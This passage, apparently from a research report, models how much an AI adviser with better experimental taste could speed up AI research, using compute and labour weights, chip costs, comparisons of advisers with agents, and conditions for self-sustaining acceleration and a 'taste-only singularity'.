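If compute is scarce, advice that makes it go further is worth a lot, and advice that only adds thinking is worth little. If people are scarce, the reverse is true. The last column is the same in every row, so the dispute over compute doesn't affect the value of an adviser whose taste multiplies both inputs.

A weight of 0.8 on compute is probably too high. The salary estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies a weight of at most about two thirds. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a leading company would keep 40 percent of its pace after losing 90 percent of its compute. With ρ at −0.2, that guess implies a weight of only 0.34, while a weight of 0.8 would leave the company with 15 percent of its pace.

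### Which of the three fits the measured adviser

Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste in chip time, which supports the version in which advice multiplies compute. It is less clear whether the adviser would also save people's time. An AI did the coding in the test, and its working time didn't count against the chip budget, so a model could get a high multiplier with plans that took a lot of work to carry out. For example, a human engineer might need much longer to set up Fable 5.1's bundles of training runs than the experts' single changes.

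Problem choice more plausibly multiplies both inputs. If a company spends three months on a model nobody wants, it wastes its engineers' work, its experiments, and perhaps the final training run. Good advice about which model to build would save all of this. However, AI models have done worse at choosing problems than at any other part of research taste, and the 2.3 figure doesn't cover it.

If a model thinks quickly and tirelessly but no better than the staff, its advice is naturally treated as multiplying only labour. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates the effect of replacing each researcher with 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast, the same scenario as in Forethought's interviews. The paper gives labour and compute equal weight and sets σ to 1. Because it also assumes that researchers working in parallel duplicate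 some of one another's work, having 30 times as many speeds up software progress only 2.8-fold, while thinking 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5-fold. The combined gain is about 15-fold.

With a = 0.8 and ρ = −0.2, the same 900-fold increase in thinking would raise research output only 2.2-fold, even without duplication, which is slightly less than the gain from an adviser whose taste is 2.3 times as good and multiplies both inputs. People who expect little from advice because compute is scarce should therefore expect even less from large numbers of ordinary AI researchers. With equal weights, however, the extra thinking would be far more valuable than the adviser, even at ρ = −0.2.

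### From research output to overall progress

Research output directly speeds up only software progress. AI models also improve because developers use more compute to train them, and an adviser doesn't change how fast the supply of chips grows. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year and training compute 4.5-fold. Together they multiply effective compute, the product of the two, by 13.5 a year. These gains multiply, so logarithms show how much each contributes:

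software's share = ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln 4.5) = 1.10 / 2.60 = 42 percent

If the adviser doubles the pace of software progress, overall progress becomes 1.42 times as fast. In the example with a = 0.8, overall progress becomes 1.07 times as fast if advice multiplies labour, 1.39 times if it multiplies compute and 1.55 times if it multiplies both. Unlimited thinking of ordinary quality would make overall progress at most 1.87 times as fast.

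Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of software progress ranging from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. Training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, and the table uses a constant 4.5-fold.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Advice multiplies labour | Advice multiplies compute | Advice multiplies both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | pretraining, small models | 1.04 | 1.20 | 1.28 |
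| 2.5-fold | pretraining, frontier models | 1.06 | 1.35 | 1.49 |
| 3-fold | pretraining | 1.07 | 1.39 | 1.55 |
| 3.5-fold | all stages of development | 1.08 | 1.42 | 1.59 |
| 10-fold | all stages of development | 1.10 | 1.56 | 1.79 |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which uses a separate model of AI research, also finds that estimates of efficiency growth differ by an order of magnitude, more than those of any other input. How fast software has been improving noticeably affects how much an adviser could speed up AI progress, but what the advice multiplies matters more. Even with 10-fold software progress, advice that multiplies only labour speeds up AI progress by about a tenth.

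The two lowest estimates come from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that much of the gain at the frontier depends on scale. If better advice can speed up only the 1.5-fold part, even an adviser that multiplies both inputs would make overall progress only 1.22 times as fast.

Davidson and Houlden instead attribute half of recent progress to software, which would raise the three results for a = 0.8 to 1.08, 1.46 and 1.65. The interviewees in Forethought's earlier study expected AI labour to make overall progress about 5 times as fast, and Davidson and Houlden use the same share to convert this to software progress 10 times as fast. But the interviewees were told to assume that compute would keep growing at its usual rate, so software progress 9 times as fast would be enough, because half of 9 plus half of 1 is 5.

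An adviser matters more if the supply of chips stops growing. In the 3-fold and 4.5-fold example, progress would then fall to 42 percent of its former pace. An adviser that multiplied both inputs would raise it to 97 percent, and one that multiplied only compute would raise it to 81 percent. These figures are too high if some of the new algorithms need larger training runs.

### When people carry out the advice

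In TasteVal, no person decided whether to run a model's experiments, so the model and its coder together were closer to an agent than to an adviser. A human team taking a model's advice would have to read the proposals, approve them and usually do some of the work.

How much human set-up time limits an adviser depends on how long the experiments take to run. Suppose a project needs 20 experiments, each of which takes an engineer eight hours to set up and two hours to run, or 200 hours in total. Advice that makes every run 2.3 times shorter cuts total run time from 40 hours to 17, but the project still takes 177 hours and finishes only 1.13 times as fast. Advice that gets the same result from 2.3 times fewer experiments cuts the project to 87 hours. Both advisers would get the same multiplier on TasteVal. If each run took two weeks, set-up time would hardly matter, and shorter runs alone would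 make the project 2.2 times as fast. Set-up time therefore slows an adviser down most when experiments are small, as they are in TasteVal. A company could remove most of the delay by letting an AI write the code while people still decided which experiments to run.

The team may also choose experiments better than TasteVal's experts did. Those experts worked alone on a problem that was new to them, while a team may have worked on the same model for years. If the team's choices are already 1.5 times as good as the best expert's, the adviser's advantage falls from 2.3 to 1.5. With a = 0.8, research output then rises by a factor of 1.09 if advice multiplies labour, 1.40 if it multiplies compute and 1.53 if it multiplies both.

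The measurement is also uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. That range gives gains of 1.03 to 1.30 if advice multiplies labour and 1.12 to 3.14 if it multiplies compute. Hiding the score roughly halved the multipliers of two other models. In the pessimistic case where Opus 5.5 lost as much and the human team lost nothing, its multiplier would fall to 1.15, and overall progress would be at most about 6 percent faster.

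A team won't follow all the advice either. If it follows the adviser for half its work, and the gain is the same everywhere, an adviser that makes both inputs 2.3 times as effective multiplies output by 1.65. The team could do better by following the advice only when its own plan is weak, since Claude rarely beat researchers' strong choices in Anthropic's comparisons. But researchers may be most likely to reject advice that contradicts their intuition. If a few surprising experiments are worth far more than the rest, a team could accept 90% of the suggestions and still miss most of the benefit.

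### What the advice costs in chips

A model that only gives advice still uses compute. A TasteVal run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, of which $100 was for 40 hours on the test's single chip, at the price Jaffe and Sherburn assume. The remaining $180 or so went to model fees for the researcher, the coder and the monitors. At this scale, running the models cost more than running the experiments.

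The fees overstate how much computing a company would have to give up, because developers charge customers more than the chips cost to run. The fees may also fall quickly. In preliminary tests, a small change that let the model reuse text it had already processed cut the researcher's fees about fivefold without affecting its performance. Fees also matter less for larger experiments. At the same chip price, a *LinMix* run with a 4-billion-parameter model would cost about $4,250, and fees of $180 would add about 4 percent.

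If the adviser takes its chips from the company's experiments, the worked example changes as follows.

| Share of experiment chips used for advice | Advice multiplies labour | Advice multiplies compute | Advice multiplies both |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.17 | 1.92 | 2.3 |
| 10 percent | 1.07 | 1.77 | 2.11 |
| 30 percent | 0.87 | 1.46 | 1.73 |

The kind of advice a model gives matters to a company that is short of chips. Advice that multiplies only labour slows research overall if the model uses more than 17 percent of the company's chips, while the threshold for advice that multiplies compute is 57 percent.

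OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute spent on coding models could mean a rise from 0.1 to 10 percent, or from 0.5 to 50 percent. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's July announcement of that model, reports that the company's internal use of AI agents, measured in tokens, grew about 22-fold over the same six months. OpenAI cautions that these figures don't by themselves measure research progress. An adviser that wrote no code might use much less compute, but the figures show how quickly a company can move chips from other research to AI labour once it finds that labour useful.

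Tadepalli shows why the supply of inference compute limits such labour. In his model, AI research consists of many tasks, and a fixed stock of chips runs the AI systems that can do some of them. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run AI systems that do the work of another 1,000. Once AI can do half of the tasks, the company has the equivalent of 2,000 researchers. An AI that can do more kinds of task then adds nothing unless the company also gets more efficient models or more chips. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out experiment compute, so a shortage of chips for experiments would be a further limit. With a = 0.8, doubling labour would raise research output by only 14 percent.

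### Advice that frees chips

An advisory model can explain how to get more work out of the chips a company has, though it can't make or install new ones. Most of a developer's chips may be busy with final training runs, customers' requests or inefficient code. Advice that reduces any of these uses can free chips for experiments.

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes gains of this kind. Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, rewrote kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's mathematics on the chips. This and its other kernel work cut the cost of serving the models by 20 percent. Sol also made text generation over 15 percent more efficient by improving a small draft model that proposes several tokens at a time for the main model to check. These are OpenAI's own figures, and it doesn't say how much its engineers contributed.

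Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips to run finished models, 30 percent for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. If advice from a model lets it run the finished models with 20 percent fewer chips, that frees 12 percent of all its chips. Moving all of these to experiments raises experiment compute from 30 to 42 percent of the total, or 1.4-fold. In the example with a = 0.8, this raises research output 1.31-fold, more than advice that only adds thinking would. But using all the freed chips for experiments would be unusual. OpenAI says demand for its models is growing faster than its capacity, so it may use many of the freed chips to serve more customers.

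Faster code for the experiments themselves helps more directly, because experiments don't have to compete with customers for the compute it saves. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a kernel already gets 50 percent of a chip's maximum performance, perfect code can only double its speed. In the example, doubling experiment compute this way would multiply research output by 1.73. If better experimental taste also made compute go 2.3 times as far, the two together would multiply research output by 3.3.

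Some of this advice needs little taste. An engineer can time a kernel in seconds and check that its output is still correct, so even an adviser with many bad ideas can be useful. Good advice about experiments is harder to recognise, but it may have more room to improve.

### What an agent would add

Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model, monitored the training, and stepped in when hardware failed or training became unstable. A model that only gave advice could have suggested the same designs, but an engineer would have had to set up the experiments. If each of 300 experiments had taken two hours to set up, that would have been 600 hours of work, or 15 working weeks.

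In the equation, an agent's main advantage over an adviser is the labour it adds for implementation. It doesn't seem to choose experiments better, since Opus 4.8 did about equally well in TasteVal whether it ran the code itself or directed a separate coder. The value of the extra labour depends on how scarce compute is. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about 4 times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. The next table shows how much a fourfold increase in labour would raise research output at ρ = −0.2, and the most that any increase in labour could raise it.

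| Weight of compute (a) | Output with 4 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 2.4 | about 220 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 32 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

If compute has a weight of 0.8, an adviser that makes compute 2.3 times as productive raises research output more than agents that make the staff four times as productive. At a weight of 0.34, the agents raise output much more, since the same adviser would raise it only 1.31-fold. A company can also use both. If taste multiplies the productivity of both compute and labor, it raises output by the same percentage whether people or agents write the code.

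Scarce compute is therefore fairly good news for anyone who prefers to build advisers instead of agents for safety reasons. If chips are the main limit, a company that does without agents gives up at most a threefold gain at a weight of 0.8, and good advice could make up for much of that. But if people's time is the main limit, the company could fall far behind competitors that use agents, even with an excellent adviser.

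Advice could also replace some of what agents do. An agent can watch a run overnight and stop it when the result is clear, while an adviser has to wait for someone to report the measurements. But the adviser can recommend beforehand that a run stop if its loss is above a certain value after 10,000 steps, and an engineer can build that rule into the training script. The adviser can't write a rule for every unexpected result. The agent's advantage would be greatest in long series of short experiments, where each result changes the next plan and people would have to carry out new advice dozens of times a day.

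## Whether the gains from better advice would compound

A better adviser speeds up research, including research on the next adviser. The next one then arrives sooner, and if it is also better, it speeds up research further. Whether the gains compound depends on how much each adviser helps and how much harder its successor is to build.

Suppose people working alone would need 12 months to develop the next adviser, and the current one makes their research 1.5 times as fast. The next one arrives after 8 months. If later advisers help no more than the current one and take the same amount of work to develop, a new one will arrive every 8 months, so progress is faster than it would be without an adviser but does not accelerate. Now suppose each new adviser makes research 1.5 times as fast as the previous one did, but takes 1.3 times as much work to develop. The wait for the next adviser shrinks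 from 8 months to 6.9 and then 6.0. If each takes 1.6 times as much work, the wait grows from 8 months to 8.5 and then 9.1, even though every adviser is better than the last.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI's own contribution would keep speeding up progress while the numbers of researchers and chips stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. They start from a model of innovation by Charles Jones, in which algorithmic efficiency, A, grows at a rate proportional to:

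R^λ / A^β

R is research effort. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. When A grows at a steady rate, extra effort offsets rising difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. The ratio λ/β, called the return to research, therefore equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R.

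If AI does some of the research, R also depends on A. Suppose a 1 percent rise in A raises R by k percent. Growth then speeds up as A rises if (λ/β) × k is greater than 1. Better algorithms raise research effort by making AI more capable, so k is itself a product, and the full condition is:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

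Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives 6.5 for the last term, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The gains compound only if the product of the three terms exceeds 1. One extra ECI point, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would therefore have to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent.

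At exactly that threshold, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points. Those points double research effort, which is just enough to double efficiency again in the same time.

The best available estimate is lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9 percent per point over those 16 points. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by only 48 percent. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, Claude would have had to make research nearly 12 times as productive.

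### How much of the calibration is guesswork

Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for the middle term. The fourfold figure is probably an overestimate, and another survey of technical workers, by METR, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The fourfold figure also describes people's productivity, whereas the condition concerns all research effort, including experiments. In the earlier calculation with equal weights, a fourfold increase in labour raised research output only 1.9-fold, which would cut the 9 percent per point to 4 percent.

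However, 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise as models improve. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent rate would be about 17 percent, above the 15 percent threshold. The average is therefore weak evidence that the current rate is below the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The next table uses the published estimates of software progress, again assuming that research effort triples each year.

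| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

With 10-fold software progress, even a 9 percent gain would be enough for acceleration. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now that companies run so many AI agents, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues are fairly open about these uncertainties and call the calibration very rough. It is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for deciding whether acceleration has begun.

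### Adding experimental taste to the loop

In the calibration, a more capable AI helps only by getting more research done with the same inference compute. An estimate from 2023 implies that each ECI point makes this compute 15 to 30 percent more productive. The effect on total research is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to inference compute. Even at 30 percent, that share would have to be more than half to reach the threshold, and at 15 percent no share would be large enough.

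Jaffe and Sherburn add the effect of better experiments. In their TasteVal results, the compute multiplier of leading models has doubled every 4.6 ECI points since GPT-5.2, compared with every 15.7 points before. At the recent rate, each point makes experiment compute about 15 percent more productive. Their condition then amounts to:

0.151 × share of spending on experiments + γ × share of spending on AI thinking > 0.154

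γ (gamma) is the 15 to 30 percent gain from the 2023 estimate, written as 0.15 to 0.3. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, the two shares add to 1. Progress is then self-sustaining for almost any split of the spending if γ is above about 0.21, as it is over most of its range.

If a third of spending still goes to human researchers, however, the condition holds only in the upper half of the range for γ, and it fails whenever experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending. This case applies to a company that uses AI only as an adviser, because it still pays people to decide which experiments to run and usually to run them.

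The same numbers give a rough estimate of what an adviser could do, assuming that a third of research spending goes to people and the rest to experiments, and ignoring the cost and benefit of the adviser's own thinking. As in the earlier calculation for a one-time speed-up, advice can multiply labour, compute or both. The last column uses the 95 percent interval for how many ECI points it takes for taste to double, which is 3.1 to 8.8.

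| What the advice multiplies | Extra research effort per ECI point | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 5% | 3 to 7% |
| Compute | 10% | 5 to 15% |
| Both | 15% | 8 to 22% |

Only advice that multiplies both inputs comes close to the 15 percent threshold, and the range is too wide to tell whether it reaches it. This kind of advice also has the weakest evidence, because it depends most on problem choice, which TasteVal does not measure.

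These figures also depend on the compute multiplier's recent acceleration, which has been observed over less than ten months of releases. At the older rate of one doubling every 15.7 points, advice that multiplied both inputs would add only about 4 percent per point.

Jaffe and Sherburn also have to assume that taste improves as much per ECI point in frontier research as it does on their small, quickly scored tasks.

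### The taste-only singularity

The AI Futures Project asks a similar question, whether improvements in taste alone could make progress faster and faster once AI has fully automated research, with no extra chips or better coding. Its forecasters call this acceleration a taste-only singularity. It happens if each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before.

Whether the gains would compound depends on two opposing rates. As AI improves, its better taste gets more value from each experiment, but each further improvement in AI takes more research effort. When the forecasters built their model, nobody had measured how quickly taste improves, so they estimated it from how fast AI had passed through the range of human ability on other tasks.

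In the median case they published in December 2025, there is no taste-only singularity, because each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last. If the first takes 6 months, the next two take 7.2 and 8.6. In their earlier forecast for *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 70 percent as long as the one before, so the doublings would take 6 months, 4.2, 2.9 and so on. Taken literally, this means infinitely many doublings in 20 months, though physical limits would end the series long before. In the December version, doublings got faster in 38 percent of simulations with Eli Lifland's settings.

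Jaffe and Sherburn put their own measurement into the model, using the settings that Daniel Kokotajlo chose in August 2026. Kokotajlo had assumed that taste doubles about every 8 ECI points. Replacing this with 4.6 has a large effect:

| Result | Taste doubles every 8 points or so | Taste doubles every 4.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
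| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |

Superintelligence here means AI that surpasses the best humans at virtually every mental task, by twice as much as the best humans surpass the median professional. The median date moves forward by about 19 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The substitution assumes that the recent trend continues for years and that problem choice improves as fast as experimental taste. The evidence on open-ended research makes the second assumption doubtful. At the slow end of the interval around the 4.6, which is 8.8 points, taste would also improve a little more slowly than Kokotajlo had already assumed, so the chance of a singularity should fall slightly instead of rising. The substitution shows how sensitive the forecast is to this one number, but it is not strong evidence for 88 percent.

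A taste-only singularity would not necessarily require AI agents. In this model, taste multiplies the value of whatever experiments a company can run, whoever writes the code. If people always followed the adviser, and the delays in carrying out its plans did not grow, the same feedback could operate, though it would start more slowly.

Tadepalli's model implies the opposite. Every research task in it is necessary, so the tasks that only people can do eventually limit the rest. At the value of σ he uses (0.61), if people kept half the tasks permanently, unlimited AI thinking could raise research output to at most about 5.9 times what people could achieve alone. In his model, AI that chooses experiments better than any human is just more efficient at that one task. He acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman taste.

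The two models therefore give different predictions for an advisory AI mainly because they make different assumptions about taste. The gains from advice could keep compounding while people did the implementation if good judgement makes everyone else's work more valuable. But if choosing experiments is one necessary task among many, engineers' time would soon limit a company's progress. Real research probably has some of both, since a much better plan makes an engineer's time more productive but still takes time to implement.

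### When the easy improvements run out

Economists have found that steady progress takes ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Tadepalli gives two examples from AI of discoveries that helped developers a lot but can't be made again: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text.

This does not by itself refute a forecast of acceleration, because the return to research already includes the rate at which ideas became harder to find in the past. Acceleration is less likely than the calibration suggests only if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster from now on than it did in the past.

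Cunningham and Manish Shetty's apple-picking model describes how that might happen. Apples stand for improvements, and AI can pick them only up to a certain height. An agent that can reach two metres picks the lower apples quickly and easily, then finds no more however long it searches. Running more copies only gets the same apples picked sooner. Progress continues if the improvements within reach are enough to build an agent that can reach three metres, and otherwise stops.

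Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR experiment consistent with this. Agents trying to speed up NanoGPT training found cheap improvements at first, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors cost more at first, about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed, but their returns fell much more slowly.

The agents' curve comes from a single run. It also shows the effect of spending more on the same model, whereas compounding depends on each new model being better. An adviser with better taste could start where the previous one stopped. Still, the TasteVal submissions suggest that models have improved mostly by tuning and combining known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that their trend may slow if further gains require new ideas.

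Progress can also stall because AI improves only part of the system. Suppose two steps of training each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient, and no further improvement to that step can more than double the original overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so an adviser might speed up work on efficiency for a while but help much less with the search for new architectures.

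### What past returns suggest

The main reply to the pessimists comes from the history of software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort put into it doubles, a number they call r. Once AI does all the research, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

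They take most of their estimates from work by Epoch AI.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Eth and Davidson put most weight on computer vision, where the range for r is 0.8 to 2.4. They report that Epoch AI's preliminary figure for language models was at least as high. Ho and Whitfill later estimated r at 1.89 for these models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. If r is 1.4, each doubling takes 82 percent as long as the last.

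Software could improve quickly even if r were below 1. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes one month. Each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year.

These estimates probably make acceleration look more likely than it is with a fixed stock of chips. They include researchers as the only input, but those researchers also had increasing compute for experiments. If some of the progress came from that compute, researchers alone would have achieved less. Tadepalli estimates that staff numbers at leading companies grow about 2.4-fold a year. If efficiency triples each year, counting only staff gives a return of about 1.3, while Cunningham and colleagues' broader measure of effort, which includes compute, gives a return of 1.

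The estimates also describe full automation, where doubling efficiency doubles the research workforce. If better advice raises research effort by only 9 percent per ECI point, doubling efficiency raises it by 48 percent, and r would have to be about 1.8 for progress to accelerate. The estimate for computer vision is below that, and the one for language models only just reaches it. Past returns therefore support compounding after full automation much more strongly than compounding through advice.

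Tadepalli's more recent calibration, from October 2026, separates two requirements. AI must become more efficient to run quickly enough, and it must take over new research tasks quickly enough. He estimates 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52), barely above the threshold of 1, and 3.45 for new tasks (range 0.60 to 8.22). In 49 percent of his simulations, both values are above 1, but he says this percentage is not the probability of an explosion.

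In 80 percent of the simulations, efficiency is the tighter limit. One of the four sources behind his efficiency figure counts only improvements that do not depend on scale. Using that source alone, the efficiency return would be about 0.1, and acceleration on fixed chips would be impossible. His result also cannot show whether a shortage of chips for experiments would stop the loop, because his model leaves out those chips.

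### Training the next adviser

Faster research produces a better adviser only after the company trains one. If the final training run takes three months, new advisers cannot arrive more than once every three months, however quickly the research goes. In the example at the start, where the waits fell from 8 months to 6, a fixed three-month run would soon make up most of the wait.

Eth and Davidson treat this as one of the two main obstacles to an explosion, along with the limited number of experiments that a fixed number of chips can run. In response to both, they argue that better algorithms make training runs and experiments more efficient, so each can become shorter over time.

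But shorter runs use up some of the progress. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, halving the length of the final run on the same chips lowers the model's score by about 4.5 ECI points, as much as doubling algorithmic efficiency raises it. At TasteVal's recent rate, 4.5 points corresponds to about one doubling of experimental taste. A company can use a doubling of efficiency to train a better adviser in the same time or an equally good one in half the time, but it cannot get both benefits in full.

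Some improvements don't require a new final training run. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single change made after training, such as better prompts or better software around the model, often helped as much in particular areas as using five times the training compute. Jaffe and Sherburn equate the apparent gain from making Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments to 1.4 months of progress. Changes like these could keep an adviser improving between training runs, but they build on the same underlying model and may run out.

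A company can also expand its stock of chips by earning more money. Better advice could lead to better products, and the revenue could pay for more chips for experiments, training and the adviser itself. Cunningham and colleagues derive a separate condition for this wider loop but leave it out of their calibration, partly because they expect it to work more slowly. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but most of what the companies spend still comes from investors. So for now, the supply of new chips depends more on investors' expectations of AI than on revenue from better models.
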